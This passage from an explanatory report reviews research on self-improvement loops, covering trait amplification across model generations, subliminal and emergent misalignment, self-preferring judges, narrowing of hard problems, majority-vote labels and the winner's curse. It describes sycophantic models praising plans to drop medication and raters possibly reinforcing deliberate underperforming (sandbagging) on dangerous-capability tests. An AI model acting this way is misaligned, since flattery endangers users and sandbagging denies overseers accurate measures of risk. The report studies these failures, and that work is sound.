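The seeded model then wrote answers or documents, and a fresh copy of the initial model trained on them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated each generation's answers to 12 questions on a scale from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. A run counted as amplification if the trait score in any cycle from the fourth on was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

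When the models imitated documents, 12 of 270 runs met this definition, or about 4%. Five involved bliss, five Nvidia and two misalignment. The clearest cases used only 30 documents per cycle, and with 50 the trait persisted or faded. Results were just as erratic when the models imitated chat answers. Superstition grew in a small Qwen model after 24 seed examples, but after 26 examples it fell to nearly zero by the sixth cycle.

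The researchers then repeated some of the chat runs in which a trait had grown. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs with the same seeded model and new random numbers, but in only 1 of 170 when they also retrained the seeded model. The second result offers limited reassurance, because the seeding was unstable and many of the retrained models probably had little of the trait to amplify. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples moved the model from the 5% level of the trait to the 40% level, and two more took it past 80%. With the original seeded model, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 runs.

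With larger samples of 250 or 1,000 new examples per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and with enough seed examples the trait lasted for at least 20 cycles. A company's flywheel would use far more than 30 examples per cycle, so plain imitation would more likely keep a fault at about its present strength. Roe and colleagues consider this good news for safety, but it also means that a flattering model will not lose the habit by training on its own answers.

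### Restarting and continuing

The results changed when Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation. In each cycle, the chosen answer came from the previous model and the rejected one from the initial model. This pairing represents a market in which users always prefer the latest version. The researchers started each cycle's training either from the initial model or from the previous cycle's weights.

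| Training | Restarting from the initial model | Continuing from the last weights |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat answers | Growth rare and erratic | Much the same for hopelessness |
| Imitating documents | Growth in 12 of 270 runs | No growth found in one Qwen model |
| Preferring the latest answers | Mostly no growth | Strong growth of superstition and bliss, moderate growth of misanthropy, very little of misalignment |

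Only preference training that carried the weights over from one cycle to the next amplified traits reliably, and it did so across a wide range of settings. It also did so when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles earlier instead of the initial model.

Continuing has little effect on imitation because a model that trains on its own unfiltered samples has nothing to correct. If $p_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, the average push on the weights is zero:

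$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\right] = 0.$$

Only chance and any distortion from the sampling settings remain. A preference pair also contains a rejected answer, which comes from the initial model. At the start of a cycle, the chosen answers come from the current model, so their average push on the weights is still about zero. The weights then move mainly because training steers them away from the initial model's answers, and this pressure has the same direction in every cycle.

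A simple calculation shows why restarting stops the growth. Let $a_j$ be the amount by which the trait in cycle $j$ exceeds its level in the initial model, and suppose that one cycle of training adds a fraction $g$ of the previous model's excess to whatever weights it starts from. Then

$$a_j = (1+g)\,a_{j-1} \ \text{ when continuing}, \qquad a_j = g\,a_{j-1} \ \text{ when restarting}.$$

With $g = 0.5$, four cycles of continuing raise a starting excess of 10 points to about 51, while four restarts reduce it to less than 1. Continuing makes the trait grow for any positive $g$, but restarting does so only if a single cycle overshoots its target. This roughly fits the one exception Roe and colleagues found, where restarted models with a constant learning rate and a large dataset gained some of the trait until the second cycle and then stopped.

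The experiment assumes that users favour the trait and does not test this. Roe and colleagues consider sycophancy a natural candidate for such a trait, since people may consistently prefer agreeable answers. They also mention that raters who reward cautious answers could reinforce a model's habit of deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities.

### The price of amplification

In most cases where a trait grew through imitation, the text became incoherent. The superstitious Qwen model reached nearly the maximum score for luck, but its answers were by then mostly lucky emojis. A hopeless 70-billion-parameter Llama model kept repeating "I'm sorry". Roe and colleagues call this trade-off a natural deterrent, because the threat is self-defeating if amplifying a trait makes the text incoherent.

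The protection is weaker under continued preference training. The judge's coherence scores often stayed high while the trait grew, although the sentences became very short. In those runs the model also chose from a wider range of next tokens at first, so shrinking variety does not fully explain the trait.

Sycophancy could avoid the trade-off even under imitation. In the runs where it grew, the models' praise was repetitive but superficially fluent. When asked about giving up medication or replacing surgery with essential oils, they called the plan brave or inspiring and never advised against it. A verifier that checks only for fluent text would accept such answers. It might even remove the trade-off for other traits by discarding the emoji strings and keeping answers that express the same trait in proper sentences.

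### Traits in unrelated text

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a tendency can also pass from one model to another through text that never mentions it. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave much more broadly. Roe and colleagues cite both papers and relied on the second effect. Their seed examples of misalignment for chat models were about money, but the test questions were about matters such as a lost wallet or a neighbour who takes your parking space.

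A simplified calculation shows how text without a trait can carry it. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then shift by a small amount $d$ as it acquires a love of luck. The shift also changes its answers to unrelated prompts slightly, by about $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ describes how those answers depend on the weights. If the student trains to match the answers under a squared-error loss, its first step is proportional to $J^{\top}Jd$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's shift is

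$$d^{\top}J^{\top}J\,d = \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher or stays where it is, whatever the prompts are about. The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights, because the same shift in weights can have a very different effect in another network.

Successive versions of a company's model often share their starting weights. If the current version flatters its users, training the next version on its spreadsheet repairs may pass on some of that tendency, even if every compliment is deleted from the logs. But this would increase the flattery only if the next version flattered more than the current one. In the training loops of Roe and colleagues, every student model started from the same weights as its teacher and was trained on data that openly showed the trait, yet it usually acquired no more of the trait than its teacher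 had.

### Models that prefer their own writing

In the self-improvement cycle that Yang and colleagues describe, the model itself can act as the judge. If it favours its own writing, that preference affects what counts as success.

Wenda Xu, Guanglei Zhu and colleagues studied this self-preference in *Pride and Prejudice* (2024). According to Roe and colleagues, Xu's team found that revising its own output can make a model more fluent but also strengthen its preference for its own writing. The stronger preference can make the model a less reliable judge.

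A hypothetical example shows the effect on capability-guided allocation. A model solves 60% of the tasks in a slice, and a judge from the same model family passes all the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The measured pass rate is 72%, and one in six accepted answers is wrong. In the next generation, the model is no better, but the judge's preference has grown and it now passes half of the wrong answers. The measured pass rate rises to 80%, and a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong. Because the slice appears to be improving in the deficiency profile, the allocation rule gives it fewer examples, and a larger share of them are wrong. A judge from another family would avoid this preference but would have others.

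Roe and colleagues' preference training is an extreme form of the same arrangement, because the latest model's answer always beats the initial model's.

### Why the results differ

Model size probably does not explain why stereotypes grew and planted traits mostly did not. Proskurina and colleagues used a much smaller model than most of those Roe and colleagues studied, but hopelessness grew in a 70-billion-parameter model too. Taori and Hashimoto also saw the same pattern in larger versions of GPT-2. Nobody has yet tested one stereotype in the same loop across a wide range of model sizes.

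The origin of the bias matters more. The link between nursing and women is in both the human data and the model's pretraining, so every restart brings it back. In the biographies experiment, the gap widened in both restarted loops. Superstition came from about two dozen examples, and each restart returned the model to weights without it. Iterated-learning theory predicts this difference, since a chain of learners drifts towards what the learners already assumed. Restarting can therefore protect a model against a habit learned in post-training, but not against a stereotype already in its initial weights.

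The definitions of growth also differ. The gap between men and women in the biographies never grew by more than about 7 points, and feedback raised the share of women in the imSitu pictures by about the same amount. The two scales are not comparable, but a researcher who required a rise of 15 points would not have counted either result as amplification. An extra 7 points could matter a lot to a company that screens job applicants.

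Selection explains most of the rest. Plain imitation doesn't reward any trait, so traits persist, fade or grow by chance. Beam search rewards whatever is most probable, and preference training rewards whatever distinguishes the winning answers. In a flywheel, the tendencies the verifier favours are therefore the most likely to grow. A program that checks whether a total is correct gives the same score to a cheerful and a gloomy explanation of the error, but a customer who rates the answer may well prefer one of them.

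## Experiments on keeping only the model's successes

The simplest criterion for a verifier is whether an answer is correct. In a common method, developers give a model problems with known answers and have it write several solutions to each. A program keeps the solutions whose final answers are right, the model trains on them, and the trained model starts the next round. People supply the problems and answers, but not the solutions. Yang and colleagues count such a loop as self-improvement even if it uses outside checks or a teacher model, as long as nobody has to label data while it runs.

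Easy problems soon dominate the training set. If a model solves easy problems 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, 100 attempts at each kind yield 90 easy examples and 10 hard ones, a ratio of nine to one. Because the developers present the same problems in each round, this ratio grows only if training changes the pass rates, whereas in the theory of selection it would multiply in every generation. If training raises the easy rate to 95% and lowers the hard rate to 5%, the next round yields 19 easy examples for each hard one.

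Some problems yield no examples at all. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. For a problem it solves 1% of the time, the chance is only 8%, and raising it to 72% takes 128 attempts.

### How hard problems drop out

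*Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) documents this narrowing in four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the first of four rounds, each model trained on human-written solutions to mathematics problems. In each later round, the latest model made eight attempts at every problem, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on the correct attempts. The model-written solutions were shorter than the human ones and covered fewer hard problems. The models stopped improving after the third round.

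The number of attempts mattered greatly. With only one or two attempts per problem, three of the four models did worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than after training on the human solutions alone. A data flywheel is closer to this case than to the one with eight attempts, because a deployed model usually answers each request once. But a deployed model also receives new requests in every round, while this loop reused the same problems.

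Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, tracked how the training data changed from round to round in models that read both images and text. The Matthew effect is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the rich getting richer. Most of the analysis used Qwen2-VL-7B, which went through five rounds of self-improvement on 7,980 mathematics problems with pictures. The original problems were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty, but the easiest level supplied 51.1% of the correct solutions and the hardest almost none. Over the rounds, problems that the model always solved took up a growing share of the training set, displacing those it solved a quarter of the time.

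That shift alone does not prove harm, since an improving model will also solve more problems every time. The change in solution length is more worrying. The hardest problems had the longest solutions in the first round, but by the fifth their solutions were the shortest, with the average length down 56.5% to 136 tokens. Making more attempts did not help for long. A model with 16 attempts per problem was 3.89 points ahead of one with four after the first round, but 0.39 points behind after the fifth.

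Lucky guesses may explain part of the shortening. Suppose a hard problem has five answer choices, and the model solves it 2% of the time and otherwise guesses at random. It picks the right answer in 21.6% of attempts, and about 90% of the solutions that pass are guesses. Training on them would teach the model to skip the reasoning on the hard problems that need it. Some of the very short solutions in this experiment contained no reasoning at all. In a variant where the model also corrected its wrong answers, discarding solutions without reasoning raised the average score from 42.87 to 44.19.

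### Restoring the balance

Ding and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. The first gave the model up to 128 attempts at the problems it usually failed. The second gave it a hint, such as the first steps of the human solution, and let it finish. The table shows average scores on three test sets and, in brackets, the share of training problems the model solved at least once.

| Model | Human solutions only | Eight attempts | Up to 128 attempts at hard problems | First steps as a hint |
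|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.0 | 21.5 (53%) | 23.8 (81%) | 25.9 (82%) |
| Mistral 7B | 28.3 | 25.2 (62%) | 28.3 (85%) | 31.2 (87%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.3 | 36.9 (69%) | 37.6 (89%) | 41.6 (90%) |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 50.0 | 52.2 (80%) | 52.4 (92%) | 55.0 (94%) |

The extra attempts test rebalancing more directly than the hints do, because they add no outside information. Making them improved on the plain loop by 1.6 points on average, but took about four to seven times as many attempts. The hints improved on the plain loop by 4.5 points with much less computation, but they feed parts of human solutions back into the loop. For two of the four models, the plain loop did worse than a single round of training on the human solutions.

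Solving more training problems did not always produce a better model. When the hint was the complete human solution, the models solved over 99% of the training problems, yet all four scored lower than when the hint was only the first steps. Ding and colleagues found that a model given the whole solution tends to skip steps. The paper also reports large gains on three other test sets, but on those sets the human-only scores for Llama 2 and Mistral are identical to two decimal places, probably because of a copying error.

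*DAST* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the number of attempts to the difficulty of each problem, over four rounds with Llama-3.1-8B on about 15,000 mathematics problems. Problems that the model solved at least 80% of the time got the standard number of attempts, those it solved between 40% and 80% of the time got three times as many, and harder ones got five times as many. For pass rates of 90% and 10%, this would reduce the ratio of easy to hard examples from 9:1 to 1.8:1. The model did better than it did with the plain recipe on a similar amount of data.

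Xue and colleagues also prompted the model with longer sample solutions for harder problems. In the first round, matching the samples to each problem's difficulty gave an average score of 41.94, while using the same level of samples for every problem gave at most 38.90. Adding more hard examples helped more than lengthening them. But with the total amount of data fixed, a mixture with even more hard examples did worse than a balanced one. They suggest that too many hard examples may damage the model's performance on simple problems. An allocation rule that keeps shifting data towards the weakest slice could have the same effect.

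Guo and colleagues compared four ways to restore the balance: capping the number of solutions per problem, repeating the solutions to hard problems, making extra attempts at each problem in proportion to the model's failures on it, and restarting the model from partway through a correct solution. In one setting, repetition cut the easiest level's share from 51.1% to 24.8% and raised the hardest level's from 1.5% to 6.6%. Repetition could not restore problems that had no correct solution.

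Rebalancing probably improves on the plain loop, but by less than the paper's headline average of 3.86 points. That figure matches the average gain on the test set most similar to the training data, counting only the best method in each of four settings. Across all four methods, four settings and three test sets, the average gain in the final round was about 1.1 points, and two of the 16 combinations of method and setting did worse than the plain loop.

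Keeping attempts from earlier rounds also helped. For InternVL2.5-4B, the second model in the study, the researchers pooled eight attempts per problem from each of five rounds. Training on the pool gave an average score of 49.68, compared with 48.13 when all 40 attempts came from one model. Successive versions of a model apparently make more varied attempts than a single version. This gives companies another reason to keep their old logs.

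### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning also rewards a model for its successes, and researchers disagree about whether it can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. They measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and a large $k$, such as 256, shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

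Training can improve a model's pass@1 and worsen its pass@256. Suppose that before training a model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 26%, and its average pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the rate on A to 90% and lowers the rate on B to 0.05%, average pass@1 rises to 45% and average pass@256 drops to 56%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning in which a program checked the answers. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage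 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

Lucky guesses could have produced the base models' lead at high numbers of attempts, since 256 attempts give many chances to hit the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models could solve. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a harder competition test, the base model had at least one for five of six problems. Programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests, showed the same crossover.

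The researchers conclude that the trained models' reasoning is already present in the base models, and that training only makes it easier to sample. As evidence, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers checked only two problems. By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger teacher outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

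Loss of coverage matters for a flywheel even though users care mostly about pass@1 and rarely ask the same question 256 times. The next round of training can learn from a problem only if the model solves it at least once, so a loop that gives up rare successes for reliable ones has fewer problems to learn from in later rounds.

The developers of ProRL, a longer form of reinforcement learning, object that earlier experiments covered too few kinds of task and stopped too soon. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), they argue that with enough time and unfamiliar tasks, a model can discover new solutions. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) tests a ProRL model on puzzles that require colouring the points of a network so that connected points have different colours. On the ordinary puzzles, training raised the success rate from 14% to 100%, but the base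 model also solved all of them within 64 attempts. On puzzles with 20 points, the trained model solved 88% in one attempt and 98% in two, while the base model solved none in one or two attempts. The paper also reports tasks on which coverage shrank.

Whether solving the 20-point puzzles counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the base model gets. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain the right solution. A company can set a more practical threshold. If the base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, its logs will almost never contain a solution, so training that makes the model solve the problem reliably has, in practice, added a new ability.

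Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why standard methods get stuck on the hardest problems. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of $G$ answers to a problem, each with a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The update weights each answer by

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's average reward and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every answer fails, all the weights are zero and the reward gives the model nothing to learn from. With eight answers per group, this happens 92% of the time for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time.

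The same formula makes GRPO less biased towards easy problems than training on successes alone. A group in which every answer is correct also gets zero weight, so problems the model has mastered stop counting. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets a weight of about 2.65. If seven are correct, each gets about 0.38, which also adds up to about 2.65. Training on successes alone would give the second problem seven times the weight of the first. GRPO can therefore correct much of the imbalance among problems the model sometimes solves but, like training on successes alone, it gives no weight to problems the model never solves.

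Cai and colleagues fill this gap with structured solutions from a teacher. They give the current model 256 attempts at each problem, choose ten problems it rarely solves and ten just beyond its ability, and train it on the teacher's solutions. They then apply reinforcement learning, and they run the whole process three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

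This is good evidence that a model can get past its earlier limits, but not that it can do so alone, since the new solutions came from outside. It agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation. The 2026 survey takes a middle position, that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens skills where the model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. Most of these experiments used mathematics or puzzles. Yue and colleagues suggest that agents that act over many steps and receive feedback from their surroundings might do better, and a flywheel with tool results is closer to that setting.

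### Loops without known answers

Users' requests rarely include the correct answer. One substitute is a majority vote, in which the model answers the same question several times and its most common answer serves as the label. Ding and colleagues call this a weaker form of supervision. Shafayat and colleagues (2025) used such votes as the reward in reinforcement learning, and R-Zero (2025) does the same with problems the model writes itself.

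A majority vote favors whichever answer the model already gives most often. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the model answers it nine times. On a question the model gets right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time, but on one it gets right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time. Suppose also that three quarters of the questions are of the first kind and that each new model is as accurate as the previous model's majority vote.

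| Round | Accuracy on the first kind | Accuracy on the second kind | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 62% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% | 72% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 75% |

A quarter of the questions end up with a wrong answer that the model always gives, even though accuracy improves in every round. Further voting cannot reveal these mistakes, because all the model's samples for such a question give the same answer. When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes, which makes voting safer unless the model's errors concentrate on one wrong answer.

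If the model also sets the questions, the labels can become less accurate even while the model improves. A loop that keeps selecting harder questions might move from ones the model gets right 70% of the time to 60% and then 50%. The accuracy of nine-vote labels would then fall from 90% to 73% to 50%. With reinforcement learning, there is the further danger that the reward measures agreement, so a model could get the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question. Occasional tests on questions with known answers would expose both problems.

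### The winner's curse

Even when the answers are known, keeping whichever change scores best on a small test can make a loop's progress look larger than it is. Some changes will score well partly by luck, and the winner is more likely than the others to be one of them. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. The same effect works in the opposite direction when a company picks slices because they scored badly. Some of those scores were unlucky, so they tend to rise on the next test even if the model hasn't improved.

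Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this in systems that rewrite their own instructions without changing the model's parameters. In each generation, a Qwen model proposes four new versions of its instruction, and the loop adopts the best one if it beats the current version on a small set of test items. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 other items that were not used to choose between them.

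The size of the effect depends on how much the candidates truly differ and how noisy the test is. If their true quality has a standard deviation of $s$ and the noise specific to each measurement a standard deviation of $e$, the measured gain of the best of four overstates its true gain by an average of

$$1.03\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}},$$

as long as the test items are new. Suppose $s$ is 3 points and $e$ is 9 points with 16 items. The winner then appears to be about 9.8 points better than the average candidate but is really only 1.0 point better. With 256 items, $e$ falls to 2.25 points. The apparent lead is 3.9 points, of which 2.5 are real, so the larger test finds a better candidate as well as giving a more honest score.

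Hu and Tang fixed the design of the main experiment in advance. Its loops ran for 20 generations and reused the same items throughout. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the 600 held-out items. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. On a task that sorts questions by type, using 256 items instead of 16 also raised the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On school mathematics, no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

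Most proposed changes were harmful. The first rewrite of a simple instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current version. The risk of a false gain is therefore greatest when the starting instruction is already good. Hu and Tang tested this with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and with GEPA, an existing program that improves instructions by analysing failures.

| System and task | Items used to choose | Reported gain | Gain on held-out items |
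|---|---|---|---|
| Good starting instruction, question types | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Good starting instruction, question types | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Good starting instruction, bank customers' queries | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Good starting instruction, bank customers' queries | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, question types | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, bank customers' queries | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, school mathematics | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |

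The first four rows average only four runs each, so the small differences in real gains are uncertain. The overstatement is much clearer, and it persisted when the researchers added four more runs.

Reusing the items may also lock in a lucky choice. Suppose an instruction with a true accuracy of 70% gets 13 of the 16 items right, or 81%. A later version with a true accuracy of 76% will usually fail to beat that score, so the loop will usually reject it. The results are consistent with this, since the scores overstated the gains from later changes by less than the model for new items predicts. But Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause, and they call lock-in only a possible mechanism. In early runs on the bank queries, the loop seemed to make the system worse. In the main experiment, the system's accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it started, well within the margin of error, although the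 loop's own score had risen by 12.5 points.

Stricter rules for accepting changes did not solve the problem. Requiring a statistically significant improvement reduced the real gain on the question-type task by 7.4 and 12.3 points, because the loop also rejected useful changes. Choosing a candidate on half of the items and confirming it on the other half did no better than taking the candidate with the best score.

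Checking the final result separately worked better. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 items the loop had never used, which took about a tenth as much testing as the loop itself. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many of the gains, and confirming an improvement of a few points would take several hundred unused items.

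The winner's curse also applies to a company that retrains a model several times and releases the version with the best score. The error could be much larger or smaller, because retrained models may vary more or less than rewritten instructions do. Hu and Tang did not test agents, whose results can change from one run to the next. This variation would add noise to the scores and, if the true differences between candidates stayed the same, increase the overstatement.

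## Trials of adding data where a model is weak

*NeoHorse-1* shifts training data towards slices where the model is weak but does not test whether this helps. Other groups have compared models trained this way with models trained on the same amount of untargeted data. Targeting usually helped, though often by only a point or two. In most of these trials, an expert program or a stronger model wrote the added examples, so the trained model's own faults were unlikely to enter them.

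### One emergency at four levels of difficulty

The fullest comparison comes from driving. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) worked with models that use camera images to plan a car's path for the next few seconds. The models often planned a path into a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked vehicle, a situation missing from the researchers' driving logs. The researchers therefore inserted parked vehicles and pedestrians into 3D reconstructions of real streets.

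The slices are four levels of difficulty, defined by the time $d$ left before a collision when the pedestrian becomes visible. A car at 4 metres per second has $4d$ metres left. It covers 2 of them during a half-second reaction delay and should stop 1 metre short, so it must brake at

$$\frac{4^2}{2(4d-3)} = \frac{8}{4d-3}\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

This ranges from 1.6 for the easiest events to 5.7 for the hardest. After each round, the researchers test the model on 200 fixed development events, 50 per level. If $m(b)$ is the failure rate at level $b$, that level's share of the next round's new events is

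$$q(b) = \frac{\max\{m(b),\,0.05\}}{\sum_{b'}\max\{m(b'),\,0.05\}}.$$

For example, with failure rates of 80%, 50%, 30% and 2%, 400 new events would divide into 194, 121, 73 and 12. The minimum of 0.05 keeps levels the model has nearly mastered in the mixture.

A rule-based program drives the car through each new event. It slows down before the parked vehicle, brakes for the pedestrian, waits and drives on. The researchers use the model's failures to choose which events to create, but the model learns only from the program's driving and from real recordings.

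The researchers score a model by having it plan from about five moments around the pedestrian's appearance in each of the program's drives. The collision-free rate is the share of these plans that avoid the pedestrian. The final figures come from another 200 events, on 20 streets that the researchers used for nothing else.

One of the models, ReCogDrive, started at 39.0%, and a first round with equal quotas for the four levels raised it to 66.7%. Four versions then continued training from that model, each for the same number of steps. The last column shows how far each final model planned to drive when no pedestrian appeared, as a percentage of the program's distance.

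| Choice of new events | After 40,000 steps | 60,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 | Distance with no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.7% | 66.7% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Equal quotas | 66.7% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.4% |
| Failure rates from the first round only | 66.7% | 69.2% | 72.3% | 72.3% | 66.5% |
| Failure rates updated every round | 66.7% | 69.2% | 72.1% | 75.1% | 66.9% |

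Allocation by failure rate gained 36.1 points from the start, compared with 30.1 for equal quotas. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding any data for the missing situation.

The evidence for updating the failure rates is weaker. Both failure-guided versions set their second-round quotas using the rates measured after the first round, so their quotas can differ only from the third round on. The updated version's final model matches the third-round model in the paper's main results on every measure, so its 2.8-point lead apparently comes from that one round. Luo and colleagues also report only one score per version, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary if the experiment were repeated.

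Results may vary considerably between runs, judging from a test of the rule for accepting a new model. Under this rule, a new model replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the development events and stays within limits on unnecessary braking and on errors in ordinary driving. Without the rule, a fourth-round model that scored 70.1% would have replaced one that scored 75.1%. The main results list a different fourth-round model, at 74.6%, so two fourth rounds with the same recipe apparently ended 4.5 points apart. That difference is larger than the one between using fixed and updated failure rates, and not much smaller than the advantage over equal quotas.

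The comparison also covers a very simple allocation, among four slices that are degrees of one emergency, each measured on 50 events. A general assistant may have hundreds of slices with a handful of tests in each. The researchers applied the method to stop signs, where the seven slices include different kinds of situation, but they did not compare it with equal quotas there.

### What the collision score misses

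In every round, 80% of the training examples were recordings of ordinary driving. This replay of old data protects skills that the loop does not target. Without it, ReCogDrive's collision-free rate after four rounds rose to 79.6%, but its error on ordinary driving grew by 41.3%. With replay at 50%, the collision-free rate was 76.7% and the error grew by 4.3%, so a smaller share of old data would have been enough in this case.

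Each event also has a control, the same street and parked vehicle with no pedestrian. When the researchers left the controls out of training, the collision-free rate rose from 75.1% to 94.4%, but the model had learned to slow down everywhere. With no pedestrian, it planned to cover only 22% of the program's distance. Its rate of unnecessary braking was still 5%, within the 10% limit for accepting a model, because that measure covers only the first half-second of each plan.

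Dropping the quality checks on the generated events had a similar effect. These checks discard flawed events, such as those where the pedestrian appears at the wrong time. Without them, the collision-free rate rose to 80.4%, but the model responded to the pedestrian less often and drove a shorter distance when the road was clear.

A developer who tuned the recipe only on the collision-free rate would therefore have removed the replay, the controls and the quality checks. A deficiency profile built on that rate would have shown progress after each removal. In the comparison of quotas, too, the two failure-guided versions drove the shortest distances on a clear road, so some of their lead may come from extra caution.

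The loop also failed to teach the missing reaction. Over five rounds, the share of events in which ReCogDrive braked harder once the pedestrian appeared rose from 4.5% to only 18.5%. The model mostly learned to slow down near parked vehicles, which the program does whether or not anyone steps out.

The collision-free rate is measured while the program drives, so it can improve while the model's own driving gets worse. For another model, AutoVLA, the rate rose from 26.1% to 57.9% in five rounds. But when AutoVLA controlled the simulated car, it collided in 75% of events, up from 36%. Simple distillation has the same weakness. The researchers then let each model drive and had the program supply the right plan from wherever the model ended up. After two rounds, AutoVLA hit the pedestrian in 12% of events.

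In tests on a real van with a dummy pedestrian, ReCogDrive passed safely in one of five trials before any of this training and in four of five after the first kind. After the second kind, it passed safely in two of five, though it had done better in simulation. Five trials are too few to rank the versions.

The models lost little of their first skill when trained on a second. After four rounds of training on stop signs, ReCogDrive's collision-free rate with pedestrians had fallen from 76.5% to 73.3%, with a low of 66.9% in between. But it stopped correctly at only 36% of the test approaches, compared with 67% for a copy that had never trained on pedestrians. Half of the data generated for the pedestrian-trained model consisted of pedestrian examples, which may explain its slower progress. The test had only ten independent approaches.

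### Finding weak skills inside a test

Whereas Luo and colleagues chose the weakness in advance, *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for weaknesses in a model's results on an existing test. A language model describes the skill each question requires, and software groups similar descriptions into a tree, from broad skills down to single questions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the questions about combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those applying trigonometry to geometry.

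EvalTree uses a statistical test to avoid labelling a small group of questions a weakness because of chance failures. With the 40% accuracy threshold that the researchers used for training data, a group of six questions counts as a weakness only if the model fails all six, which would happen less than 5% of the time if its true success rate were 40%. EvalTree also checks that the larger subgroups within a group are weak, so that it doesn't label all of algebra a weakness because of one topic. It does not correct for the number of groups it tests, so some false positives will remain.

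Zeng and colleagues tested the accuracy of the diagnosis by simulating test results for a model with ten known weaknesses. When the weaknesses were deepest, an average of 71% of the questions under each skill that EvalTree flagged belonged to a true weakness. The figures for two earlier methods were 48% and 35%. Those methods covered more of the true weaknesses, but did so by naming very broad topics.

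The researchers then had GPT-4o mini write 128 new problems and solutions on the nine weakest skills of Llama 3.1 8B. Training on them raised Llama's accuracy on unseen MATH questions 2.5 times as much as training on 128 general mathematics problems did. The result is an average of five runs, so it is less likely than the driving result to be due to chance in training. However, the ratio gives little information about the size of the gain, and the experiment covered only one round and did not test skills outside the benchmark.

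EvalTree also found a weakness that developers should not fix. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low, behind much weaker models, on a group of requests about inclusive and ethical communication. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. An allocation rule based on these votes would have added more examples of compliance to the training data.

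### Diagnosis by grading criterion

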